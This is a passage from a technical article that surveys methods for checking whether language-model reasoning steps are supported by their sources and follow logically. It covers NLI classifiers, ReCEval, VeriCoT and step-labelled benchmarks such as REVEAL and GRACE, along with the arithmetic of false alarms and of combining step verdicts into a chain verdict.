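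The best MiniCheck model nearly matches GPT-4 at less than a 400th of the cost, mainly because of its synthetic training data. The same Flan-T5 model trained on 163,000 ANLI examples, without the synthetic data, averaged only 61.4%. Scores also vary widely by source. The best MiniCheck model scored 59.0% on answers to experts' questions and 86.2% on reasoning steps from REVEAL, a dataset by Jacovi and colleagues.

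The prompted models in this table are old. Current ones are far more capable, and even small ones can now do well. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) checked 2,035 scientific and clinical claims with a DeBERTa NLI model and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, run on a laptop graphics card. Macro-F1, which averages performance over supported claims, contradicted claims and claims without enough evidence, was 0.79 for Qwen3 8B, 0.72 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.64 for Mistral 7B, but only 0.32 for DeBERTa.

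Most of DeBERTa's failure came from how the researchers combined its outputs. They gave it the five most relevant sentences one at a time, added up the entailment and contradiction probabilities, weighted by relevance, and ignored the neutral ones. A claim counted as supported if

$$\frac{S_{\text{ent}}}{S_{\text{ent}} + S_{\text{con}}} \ge 0.52,$$

where $S_{\text{ent}}$ and $S_{\text{con}}$ are the two sums. For one claim, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral. The remaining 3% split roughly into 1.65% entailment and 1.35% contradiction, which gives a ratio of 0.55, so the rule counted the claim as supported. Of the 1,025 claims without enough evidence, the rule got 978 wrong.

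The researchers had chosen this rule on a development set in which every claim was either supported or contradicted, so answering "not enough evidence" was always a mistake. One alternative they rejected, which uses the highest entailment and contradiction probabilities directly, would probably have avoided many of these errors, because an almost entirely neutral result can't reach a threshold of 0.5. On the scientific claims, which were all supported or contradicted, DeBERTa's accuracy was 74%, within the prompted models' range of 70% to 78%.

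In *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation*, Rashno and Zulkernine (2026) found that a larger DeBERTa NLI model and a prompted model each agreed with human labels on 84% of 56 pairs of claims and evidence. They chose DeBERTa because it didn't need another call to the large model. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way.

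A MiniCheck-type model is a sensible first checker for sub-answers when there are thousands of statements to check. For only a few, a strong prompted model costs little and can also explain its verdict. In either case, labelling a sample from the actual source material by hand is worthwhile because results vary so much between datasets.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Suppose a model writes 1,000 sub-answers and the source doesn't support 100 of them. A checker that is right 90% of the time on both supported and unsupported sub-answers will flag 90 of the unsupported ones. It will also flag 10% of the 900 supported ones, which is another 90. So half of its 180 flags are wrong.

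In general, if $u$ is the share of unsupported sub-answers, $d$ the share of these that the checker flags, and $f$ the share of supported sub-answers that it flags by mistake, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are false} = \frac{(1-u)f}{(1-u)f + ud}.$$

The sub-answers that pass are much safer. In the example, 820 pass and only 10 of them are unsupported, or 1.2%.

Actual checkers can be worse than this. Qwen3 8B, the best model in Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues' test, wrongly accepted only 37 of 1,177 claims that were contradicted or lacked evidence, but it failed to accept about 37% of the supported ones. If its error rates stayed the same and 10% of sub-answers were unsupported, more than three quarters of the sub-answers it flagged would in fact be supported.

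Raising the threshold catches more unsupported sub-answers but produces more false alarms. The usual threshold for MiniCheck is 0.5, and small changes have little effect because most checkers output numbers close to 0 or 1. Dixit and Pandey use 0.60 for both entailment and contradiction, with a margin of 0.10, and their system can answer "uncertain". Laban and colleagues use labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each dataset. That is the best option if labels are available, but the examples should include unsupported statements, which Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues' development set lacked.

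Running a second checker on only the flagged sub-answers can also reduce false alarms. If it is also right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the first checker's, it confirms 81 of the 90 real problems and 9 of the 90 false alarms. Only one alarm in ten is then false, but the two checkers together miss 19 unsupported sub-answers instead of 10. Real checkers share some weaknesses, so the improvement would be smaller.

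The results depend on how the verdicts are combined. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues required the NLI model and the prompted model to agree before calling a claim supported or contradicted. This corrected 11 of Qwen3's mistakes but overrode 133 of its correct verdicts. Requiring both checkers to agree before raising an alarm would instead reduce false alarms and increase missed problems.

### Errors to expect

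A checker given one sentence at a time will miss evidence spread over several. One of Chen and colleagues' questions was who sang "It Must Have Been Love". The answer, Roxette, is in a sentence that describes the group as a Swedish pop duo, and the song appears only later in the text. The classifier was given only the first sentence and rejected the correct answer. Chen and colleagues read 300 errors, of which 31 were of this kind. MiniCheck's training data was designed to address this problem, and a prompted model can take all the passages as input together. But all the methods in *TRUE* became less accurate when the source exceeded about 200 words.

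Missing background knowledge causes rejections that are harder to judge. In one case, the classifier rejected the statement that John von Neumann developed the central processing unit. The premise was only that he had distributed a report on the EDVAC, an early computer. The dataset gives von Neumann as the correct answer, so the rejection counted as an error. Chen and colleagues argue that rejecting the statement was better, because the passage doesn't mention the processor. They found 67 such cases among the 300 errors. They are right if the goal is context faithfulness, and the remedy is a better passage. In other cases the classifier is too strict. It rejected the statement that Florida's railroads led to the growth of towns, although according to the source, towns grew along the line after it was built.

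Giri and colleagues found that bart-large-mnli, a widely used NLI model, gave a contradiction probability of about 0.99 to unrelated text as well as to real contradictions. A passage about a different subject could therefore make the correct date for The Shins look false. The training data may be partly responsible, since a contradiction label often assumes that both sentences describe the same situation, as in Bowman and colleagues' example of the two boats. Giri and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the entailment probabilities. A checker for sub-answers can do the same and record "not supported" instead of "false".

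Not all current models have this fault. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues' rule similarly mislabelled 697 clinical claims as contradicted. But for most of the claims it got wrong that lacked enough evidence, the DeBERTa classifier had put over 90% of the probability on neutral, meaning that the sentences didn't settle the claim, and the rule discarded that information.

Classifiers can also mistake shared words for support. One of Chen and colleagues' sources says that Merle Dixon, a character in *The Walking Dead*, has a younger brother called Daryl. The classifier accepted the statement that Daryl is "darrell brother", meaning his own brother. In an example from *TRUE*, the source says that Tommy Lee produced some tracks and Michael Beinhorn played drums on them, while the other text swaps the two names. On the dataset containing this example, a simple measure of word overlap scores 51%,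 barely better than chance, but T5-11B scores 86% and SummaC 88%. Large or well-trained classifiers therefore handle most swaps of this kind, but they still miss some subtle ones. The three best methods all accepted "philately" as a French word because the source said it was the English version of one.

Numbers and negation are difficult for a similar reason, since one small change can reverse the verdict. A summary in *TRUE* gives a woman's age at death as 87 when the source gives 92. With negation, "The Shins did not form until 1996" supports the sub-answer, but "The Shins did not form in 1996" contradicts it.

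In a 2026 study, Giri and colleagues replaced names and numbers in the source documents, and their full system detected none of the 15 altered documents. This result gives little evidence about whether a classifier can tell 87 from 92, because their NLI model compared the generated answer with the retrieved documents. If the answer repeats an altered number, the document supports it, as with the misprinted date for The Shins.

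A more direct test takes statements that the source supports and changes one detail in each. For the band chain, the tester could check 1996, 1992 and "not in 1996" against the same sentence. A usable checker should accept the first and reject the other two.

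## Checking that each step follows and scoring the whole chain

A source may support both dates in the band chain without comparing them, so the two sub-answers serve as the premise for the comparison. The classifier assumes the premise is true, so a false step can pass if a sub-answer is wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a model that drops a pair of parentheses from a logical expression and then evaluates the wrong expression correctly. It is unclear whether the later steps should count as correct, and the paper's dataset avoids the problem by discarding everything after the first error. With a decomposed chain, a tester can keep the later steps and record separately whether each one follows from its premises and whether those premises passed their own checks.

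### ReCEval

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, treat a reasoning chain as an informal proof. Their method scores whether each step follows, whether it conflicts with anything earlier, and whether it helps to reach the answer. It works like this:

1. Split each step into units that make one claim each. A program that finds the subject, verb and object of each clause does the splitting, and the conjunctions help to show which unit is the conclusion. In "The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore formed in 2004, so The Shins formed first", the conclusion comes after "so". A unit that follows "because" or "since" is a premise.

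2. Join the premise units $p_i$ of step $i$ and calculate the probability that they entail its conclusion $c_i$:

$$\text{intra}_i = P_{\text{entail}}(p_i;\, c_i).$$

A conclusion that its premises neither entail nor contradict gets a low score. Because people often leave out obvious premises, a second, looser version of the score measures how much the premises raise the probability that a language model generates the conclusion.

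3. Compare the conclusion with each earlier conclusion and each sentence of the input, and subtract the highest contradiction probability from one:

$$\text{inter}_i = 1 - \max_r P_{\text{contradict}}(r;\, c_i).$$

4. Measure how much the step $s_i$ helps to predict the chain's answer $\hat{a}$:

$$\text{gain}_i = \log g[s_1, \dots, s_i](\hat{a}) - \log g'[s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}](\hat{a}),$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are language models trained to predict the text with and without the new step. If the comparison of the two dates raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.95, the gain is about 0.64. Repeating a date should add almost nothing.

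5. For each kind of score, take the lowest value over all the steps. The chain ends up with separate scores for correctness and informativeness.

In one of their examples, the question is what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth. The model's reasoning goes from Earth being a planet to the Moon and Earth both being planets, which doesn't follow and doesn't help answer the question. It then goes from "gravity causes orbits" to gravity making the Moon orbit Earth, without having established that the Moon orbits Earth. The model's answer, Earth's gravity, is still right.

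The contradiction score can miss errors in comparisons. If the band chain wrongly concluded that Paramore formed first, neither date alone would contradict this, so only the entailment score could catch the error. In a decomposed chain, the premises tend to be in earlier sub-answers rather than in the same sentence as the conclusion, so the tester has to collect them before calculating $\text{intra}_i$.

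A false step that leads to a wrong answer can have a high information gain, because the gain depends on the answer that the chain gives. The gain also comes from a separate model, so it can't show whether the model that wrote the chain relied on the step.

Scoring a chain by its minimum gain penalizes many sound chains. Every step had a positive gain in only 72.7% of the sound human-written chains, compared with 35% to 39% of chains with a repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant sentence added. Adding up the gains over three consecutive steps raises the share to 92% for the sound chains, but also to 81% to 83% for the padded ones, so most of the difference between them disappears.

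### Planted errors and model-written chains

Prasad and colleagues tested the scores on three datasets. They planted one error at a time in EntailmentBank's human-written chains about science. For GSM8K (school mathematics) and DROP (questions about a paragraph), they used model-written chains that people had rated. The table shows how well ReCEval's correctness scores matched the planted errors and human ratings.

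| Error or rating | EntailmentBank (planted) | GSM8K | DROP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Negation | 0.88 | not labelled | not labelled |
| Swap | 0.39 | not labelled | not labelled |
| Logical error | not planted | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Overall quality | not applicable | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The measure is Somers' D, a rank correlation. Given a chain with an error and a chain without it, a correlation of $D$ means that the sound chain scores higher with probability $(1 + D)/2$, ignoring ties. This probability is about 94% for planted hallucinations. For two chains with different quality ratings, the higher-rated chain scores higher 68% of the time on GSM8K and 61% on DROP, compared with 50% for guessing.

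The planted errors are unusually easy to detect. In one example, the premises are that the Moon orbits planets and that Earth is a planet. Changing the conclusion to say that the Moon does not orbit Earth lowers the chain's score from 0.91 to 0.25. The premises are all present, the word "so" marks the conclusion, and the altered sentence looks much like a contradiction from an NLI dataset.

Model-written chains are messier and can contain several errors each. On GSM8K, some of these are arithmetic mistakes, which a calculator would catch more reliably than an entailment classifier. Fewer than 20% of the DROP chains have more than one step, so most have no inference between steps to check.

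Overall quality is also a vaguer target than a single type of error, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, because the correlation for hallucinations alone falls from 0.89 on EntailmentBank to 0.28 on GSM8K. The informativeness score's correlation with redundant information falls less, from 0.67 for planted errors to 0.55 on GSM8K, and rises to 0.83 on DROP. The results on planted errors show that the method can recognise a bad conclusion in a tidy argument, but a tester has to label some of a particular model's chains to find out how many of their faulty steps it would catch.

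Even the planted-error results somewhat overstate performance, since Prasad and colleagues calculated the correlation for each variant of a score and reported the highest. On their development data, the entailment score's correlation for hallucinations was 0.71 with automatic splitting and 0.89 with the dataset's own premises and conclusions, so splitting the step correctly evidently matters a lot. The contradiction score's correlation was 0.90 for negation but only 0.14 for hallucinations, probably because an invented conclusion is usually neutral toward the earlier steps.

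### Showing the checker only what a step needs

If a step's premises aren't in the same sentence, the method has to select them. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 number every statement in its chain and cite the ones each step used. A step might begin "#6 (by #1, #4)". They then used a separate prompt to give the model only that step and its cited statements, and asked whether the reasoning was correct.

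They compared this with two alternatives on six tasks, each with 50 valid and 50 faulty examples:

| What the checker sees | Valid accepted | Faulty caught | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole chain at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step, with all earlier statements | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step, with only the cited statements | 85% | 54% | 69% |

When given the whole chain, GPT-3.5 accepted nearly everything. Isolating the steps helped it find errors, and removing irrelevant statements made it better at recognising both valid and faulty reasoning. Without a worked example in the prompt, the average fell from 69% to 53%. Current models are much stronger and probably less affected by irrelevant text, so these figures support the procedure better than they indicate today's error rates.

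The method depends on correct citations. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the statement about the difference, so the check rejected a sound calculation. Short premises can also hide a misunderstanding. When asked how many pennies Melanie has, the model converted her quarters into pennies, although the question was about penny coins. The check missed this because the conversion is valid if "pennies" means an amount of money.

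In some tasks, the steps don't each rely on a small set of premises. When joining the last letters of several words, one of the six tasks, each step depends on all the earlier ones, and accuracy was 51% with or without the new format.

The premises can also be chosen after the chain is written. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) prompts GPT-5 to identify which earlier steps a given step directly relies on, so the check also works on free-form chains that don't cite their premises. However, GPT-5 can only identify statements that would support the step, and the model that wrote the chain may have reached it some other way. In factored decomposition, the placeholders in the sub-questions already record some of the links between steps.

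### Premises that nobody wrote down

A missing premise is harder to deal with than a wrong citation because the checker has nothing to retrieve. In *Entailer*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) had a model write the missing premises. Their system works backwards from a possible answer.

Suppose the statement is "A suit of armor conducts electricity", which the model is unsure about. It generates two premises: the suit is made of metal, and metals conduct electricity. It then asks itself whether each premise is true and whether together they entail the statement. If $s(p_j)$ is its confidence in premise $p_j$ and $s_e$ its confidence in the inference, the score of the proof is

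$$s_{\text{proof}} = s_e \prod_j s(p_j).$$

If two premises and the inference each score 0.95, the proof scores 0.86. The system keeps the proof only if this score is higher than the model's direct confidence in the statement, and it can try to prove the premises in the same way. Breaking a statement down therefore helps when the model is more confident in the parts than in the statement itself.

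Choosing the answer with the best proof was about as accurate as asking the model directly. Both methods scored 75.2% on one set of science questions. On another, choosing by proof scored 75.4% and asking directly scored 74.1%. For correct answers, human judges found that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of cases.

Tafjord and colleagues also examined 51 questions that the proofs got wrong and the direct method got right. A false belief caused 33% of these errors. For example, the model accepted a proof's statement that desert plants grow closer together to conserve water. Another 47% were reasoning errors, most often a premise that nearly repeated the conclusion, and the rest came from flawed questions.

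A premise that nearly repeats the conclusion is a problem for any entailment check, since every sentence entails itself. If "The Shins formed before Paramore" is already among the premises, the comparison step will pass even if both dates are missing. A tester should exclude such premises.

Self-questioning also doesn't establish context faithfulness or truth. If the model is wrong about a fact, it may well confirm the same mistake when asked. A generated premise therefore needs to be checked against a source before it can support anything else.

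### Translating steps into logic

For some steps, a program can replace the entailment classifier. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. A solver called Z3 then determines whether the new formula follows from the earlier ones. For the bands, the formulas might be

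$$f(\text{Shins}) = 1996, \quad f(\text{Paramore}) = 2004, \quad f(\text{Shins}) < f(\text{Paramore}),$$

where $f$ gives the year in which a band formed. The third follows from the other two, and the solver can prove it.

If a formula neither follows from the earlier ones nor contradicts them, VeriCoT prompts the language model for a missing premise from the question, the source or common sense. In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the next step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The model adds the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step then follows.

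The same example shows that the solver's verdict depends on the exact premise. Feng and colleagues say that VeriCoT would find a contradiction if the step claimed that Charlie is at most 15. But the added rule only implies that he is at most 18, so he could still be 15 or younger. The solver should therefore find the claim unsupported, not contradictory. To refute it, VeriCoT would also need a rule that gives a minimum age.

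| Dataset | Chains that pass | Chains that pass without added premises | Answers correct when the chain passes | Answers correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 3.3% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 2.9% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 0.6% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Almost no chain passed without added premises, so the written steps nearly always depended on something unstated. On ProofWriter, a pass was good evidence that the answer was correct. On BioASQ, a pass added only about three points to the overall accuracy, and three quarters of the chains failed.

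A pass means that the translated steps follow from the premises, including those that the model added. A chain can therefore pass even if the model mistranslated a step or invented a premise to make a step follow. Feng and colleagues used another prompt to judge the premises, and 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones were rated acceptable.

When the model could revise its chains using the solver's feedback, the pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but accuracy among the passing chains fell from 94.1% to 90.1%. A pass is therefore slightly weaker evidence of accuracy after revision.

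A failed check does not always mean that the reasoning is wrong. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) applied a similar method to 386 human-written derivations that cite premises at each step. Only 52.3% of the derivations met all the criteria. Of the 1,305 steps tested, 230 did not follow from their cited premises, but 191 of those did follow when the solver was given all the premises in the problem. Ansari and Liza attributed 21 of the other 39 failures to errors in human reasoning, 11 to errors in translation and 7 to errors in the dataset.

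In one of the 191, the conclusion is that some German politician belonged to two particular parliaments. The cited premise is that Heinrich Schmidt was a member of both. The conclusion is right, but it also depends on a premise the writer didn't cite, which is that Schmidt was a German politician.

This suggests checking a step against its cited premises first and, if it fails, against all the premises. If it passes the second check, the tester should record a missing citation instead of a reasoning error. Extra premises don't make a solver less accurate, though they did lower GPT-3.5's accuracy.

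A step can still pass by mistake for two reasons. Its translation may have changed the meaning, which Ansari and Liza found in four of the 50 passing steps they compared with their translations. For example, an inclusive "or" had become an exclusive one. The premises may also contradict each other, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement. If a chain gives both 1992 and 1996 as the year The Shins formed, a solver will accept that Paramore formed first. The premises therefore need a consistency check before the solver tests any conclusion.

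### From step verdicts to a chain verdict

Under the strict rule, a chain passes only if every step does. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of sound steps (90% specificity) and its errors are independent. A sound chain of $n$ steps then passes with probability $0.9^n$, which is 73% for three steps, 59% for five and 35% for ten. For 90% of sound five-step chains to pass, the checker would have to accept about 98% of sound steps.

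The rule is much better at rejecting faulty chains. If one of the five steps is wrong, and the checker catches 90% of wrong steps and passes 90% of correct ones, the chain passes with probability $0.1 \times 0.9^4$, or about 6.6%. If one chain in ten has such an error, nearly 99% of the chains that pass are sound, but about 80% of the chains that fail are also sound. A failed chain should therefore get a second check, with the suspicious step marked.

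Instead of counting passes, a tester can combine the scores. These invented chains show how the usual rules differ:

| Step scores | Minimum | Product | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five steps at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Ten steps at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Four at 0.99, one at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Three at 0.99, two at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The average is a poor way to judge whether a whole chain is sound. It gives 0.81 to a chain with one step that is almost certainly wrong, and adding obviously true steps would raise the score further. The minimum identifies the weakest step but doesn't reflect how many other steps are doubtful. Requiring the minimum to reach a threshold is the same as requiring every step to reach it, so the 59% problem remains.

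When the step scores are multiplied, each uncertain step lowers the result, so long chains score lower. This is right if the scores are accurate probabilities. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each score as the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct. The product is then the probability that the whole chain is correct, even if the steps aren't independent. But classifier scores are often not accurate probabilities, and small errors in them compound over a long chain.

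The choice of rule may matter less when the scores only rank chains. Fadeeva and colleagues used a verifier trained on mathematics to weight the votes of several chains per question. Mean accuracy over five benchmarks was 61.1% with the minimum, 59.4% with the product and 56.9% with the average. When the verifier guided the writing of the chains instead, the average (63.3%) and the product (63.1%) did slightly better than the minimum (61.7%). These experiments measured the accuracy of final answers, so they don't show which rule is best for accepting or rejecting a single chain.

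None of the rules can detect a chain whose steps are correct but don't lead to a solution. In one of Fadeeva and colleagues' examples, the model kept calculating further terms of a sequence without reaching the argument that solves the problem. Its steps scored 0.999 or 1.000 because each was correct. ReCEval's information gain is meant to detect this kind of failure.

The score for a logical step also has to combine its entailment score with the uncertainty about its premises. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) averages the entailment score over the possible combinations of sound and unsound earlier claims. Suppose each band date has an independent 0.9 probability of being right, and the comparison scores 0.98 if both are right and 0 otherwise. The combined score is then $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.98$, or about 0.79. This already includes the uncertainty about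 the dates, so multiplying it by the dates' scores would count that uncertainty twice.

### Correlated errors

Errors on different steps may not be independent, because the same checker examines every step of a chain, often with the same names and phrasing. If it misreads a band's name in one step, it may misread it in the others. In the extreme case, it accepts either all the steps of a sound chain or none of them, and a five-step chain passes 90% of the time instead of the 59% expected under independence.

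When the checker's errors are correlated, the strict rule rejects fewer sound chains, but it also passes more chains that have several wrong steps. If a chain has two wrong steps and the checker misses 10% of wrong steps, it misses both 1% of the time when its errors are independent and 10% of the time when they are fully correlated.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured such a correlation across answers to the same question. Automatic checkers compared eight answers per question with the correct one, and the errors within each group had a correlation $\rho$ of 0.53. The usual formula for the effective number of independent checks gives

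$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7.$$

This correlation may not be the same for steps within a chain, and Xin notes that differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of it. For illustration, if a checker's error rate followed a beta distribution across chains, with enough variation to produce this correlation, about 80% of sound five-step chains would pass.

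Repeating the same check doesn't remove errors that the runs share. On one set of arithmetic problems, Ling and colleagues checked each step by majority vote over several runs of GPT-3.5. Going from one run to ten raised the share of valid chains accepted from 86% to 92%, but the share of faulty chains caught rose only from 38% to 40%. The model apparently missed the same errors each time, so a different kind of checker would probably help more than further runs.

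Another approach is to judge all the steps together. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) gives a model the chain and the correct final answer, then searches for the true/false step labels that have the highest joint probability with that answer. The search changes one label at a time and usually keeps changes that raise this probability. With four small models, the method labelled 91% to 96% of steps correctly on artificial logic problems, while the best prompting method reached 69%. The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, where the method scored 61% to 75% and the best prompting method for each model scored 57% to 70%.

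The search needs the correct answer, which someone checking a new question doesn't have. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a model on the labels from the search so that it could judge steps without the answer.

For any of these methods, it is best to measure directly how often sound chains pass. A tester can collect chains that people have judged sound, group them by length, and count how many in each group pass every check. The resulting pass rates reflect any correlation between the checker's errors, and they show whether the threshold that worked for single sub-answers is too strict for a whole chain.

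## How often step checkers agree with human labels

Measuring how often a checker is right requires chains in which people have judged every step, and these take a lot of work to collect. Jacovi and colleagues had five people label each chain in REVEAL, their 2024 dataset, and one step could take five to ten minutes. GRACE, which Pham and colleagues published in 2026, covers newer models and sorts their mistakes into types.

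### Support is easier to check than inference

REVEAL's main part contains 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps. Three language models from 2022 and 2023 generated the chains to answer 704 questions, which range from yes/no questions to estimates such as how much water a school uses in a week. The models had no access to outside sources. A search program then retrieved three Wikipedia paragraphs for each attribution step, and annotators read them until one fully supported or contradicted the step. In a separate task, annotators judged whether each logical step followed from the earlier ones, taking any stated facts as true.

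The paragraphs fully supported only 43.8% of the attribution steps, while 87.5% of the logical steps were sound. Only 200 chains passed every step.

Jacovi and colleagues then compared several checkers' answers with these labels. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. The last row is calculated from the share of each answer in the data.

| Checker | Does the paragraph support the step? | Supported, contradicted or neither? | Does the step follow? |
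| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 trained on NLI data (11 billion parameters) | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L, prompted | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM (540 billion), prompted | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 (20 billion), prompted | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |
| Always the most common answer | 43 | 27 | 44 |

The T5 classifier was the best at recognising support, ahead of a model almost 50 times its size. On inference, it barely beat a checker that accepts every step, with F1 scores of 57.6 for sound steps and 37.1 for faulty ones. If a fifth of the steps were faulty, these scores imply that it accepted about 43% of the sound steps and caught about 75% of the faulty ones. If its errors were also independent, it would pass a sound chain with two logical steps less than a fifth of the time. GPT-3 was biased towards accepting steps, and by the same calculation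 it caught only about a quarter of the faulty ones.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims doesn't prepare a classifier for complex inferences. The input may also have contributed. Their published prompt for this task contains the earlier steps but not the question, and many chains end with a sentence like "So the answer is no". If the classifier received the same text, its input didn't show what "no" referred to. Writing the conclusion out in full, as in "The Shins formed before Paramore", avoids this problem.

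The T5 classifier's low score in the middle column is less surprising, since the model outputs only an entailment probability. Contradictions also made up just 6% of the cases. This is another reason to record a failed sub-answer as "not supported" instead of "false".

### True steps without support

The search found no support or contradiction for 38.6% of the attribution steps. Jacovi and colleagues re-examined 40 of these, ten from each source of questions, and judged 21 of them true. These had failed for several reasons:

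- In 13 cases, the paragraphs were relevant but the annotator needed some further knowledge or reasoning. One step stated that Deborah Estrin belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery, and the evidence mentioned only "ACM".
- In 6 cases, the paragraphs were irrelevant. A step about the size of a king-size bed was correct, but the search hadn't found the dimensions.
- One step made two claims, that the windmill dunk is part of basketball and that it isn't part of hockey. The evidence supported only the basketball claim.
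- One step mentioned "Brown" without a first name, so the search missed the basketball player Jaylen Brown.

At least one of the 19 steps judged false seems to be true. It gives the volume of the oceans as 1.3 × 10²¹ litres, which is about right. The researchers objected in a note that the oceans hold far more than 1.3 × 10¹² litres, so they probably misread the exponent.

They estimate that roughly half of the unsupported cases result from imperfect retrieval. That figure seems to count all 21 true steps, but the evidence was irrelevant for only seven of them, including the one about Brown. Better search might help with some of the 13, for example by finding a second paragraph that spells out the abbreviation.

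### Errors with the source in view

A step in REVEAL can fail because the search did not find the right evidence. GRACE avoids this by giving the model the documents before it writes and instructing it to use only those. GRACE's questions come from two sets that require combining facts from Wikipedia and two sets of logic questions from entrance and civil service exams.

Pham and colleagues had ten models write roughly 160,000 chains. To find the kinds of mistakes in them, they had Qwen3.5-27B write free-form criticisms of a sample of steps. A program sorted about 30,000 criticisms into 138 groups, which the researchers merged into eight types. The table lists the four types for the Wikipedia questions first, followed by the four for the exam questions.

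| Error type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Groundedness violation | No document gives the place where the film director Mario Bava died. The model settles on Rome because a document mentions an embassy there. |
| Contradiction | According to the document, the French won the Battle of Borodino. The model names the Russians as the winners. |
| Confusion | "Hogeschool" is the Dutch term for a type of college, and Finland has a different one. The model uses the Dutch term for both countries. |
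| Evidence neglect | The model claims that the documents don't date the Circus Maximus, although one does. |
| Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to influence legislation. The model turns this into a claim that the inability to unite is necessary. |
| Wrong argument reading | The model treats Napoleon as a member of the alliance that fought against him. |
| Rule violation | A rule of the puzzle is that Berto does not go to Canada. The model sends him there. |
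| Overreaching claim | "Almost all" advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas. The model concludes that every advance does. |

The researchers found the same eight types when they repeated the process with criticisms from Gemma-4-31B. How often each type occurs is less certain, because reversed reasoning accounted for 13% of the errors in the exam questions when they sorted Gemma's criticisms into the original groups, compared with 26% for Qwen's.

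Three open models judged all the chains and agreed unanimously on 79.2% of the steps. To make the test set difficult, Pham and colleagues selected chains on which these models disagreed, and people labelled the steps. The test set has 437 chains with 2,044 steps, of which 29% to 49% were unfaithful to the source, depending on the dataset.

Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. In one, the model was asked for the main airport in the city where a footballer's club is based. It correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda, but it relied on the fact that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which wasn't in the documents. In another, the model first accepted an argument that a bicycle seller had committed fraud. It corrected this in the next step, because the seller hadn't known about the defect, and chose the right answer. Both chains fail under the strict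 rule, though a reader might well forgive the second. Because of how the researchers chose the chains, the 49.5% isn't an estimate of how often chains with unfaithful steps reach the correct answer in ordinary use.

The next table shows how well some of the models found the unfaithful steps and named the type of error.

| Checker | Finding unfaithful steps (F1) | Naming the error type (macro-F1) |
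| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |

F1 probably refers to the unfaithful steps, in which case flagging every step would score about 55. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored lower. Training on steps that the three judges had mostly agreed about raised its score close to those of models several times its size.

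The way the test set was selected probably lowered some models' scores more than others. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B (which scored 75.7) were two of the three judges whose disagreements determined which chains to include. When judges disagree on a yes/no label, at least one is wrong, so a set chosen this way contains unusually many of the judges' mistakes.

Gemini's 81.5 on GRACE and the T5 classifier's 88.4 on REVEAL aren't directly comparable because they are different measures on different material. REVEAL's main part leaves out the chains its annotators disagreed on, while GRACE's test set concentrates on chains that models disagreed on. The main GRACE results include no small NLI classifier, so they don't show whether one would still perform as well as prompted models.

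Results on summaries suggest that it might not. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on 2,044 summary sentences, coincidentally the same total as GRACE's. After they removed ambiguous sentences, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5. It caught 26% of the unfaithful sentences, while GPT-5 caught 71%. GPT-5 may have had some advantage, because it was one of five models the researchers used to flag labels for review.

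### One verdict per chain or one per step

Jacovi and colleagues also had the model judge a whole chain in two ways, either by giving a single verdict on the chain or by judging each step and failing the chain if any step failed.

| Model | Single verdict (macro-F1) | Step verdicts combined (macro-F1) | Single verdict (F1, correct chains) | Step verdicts combined (F1, correct chains) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
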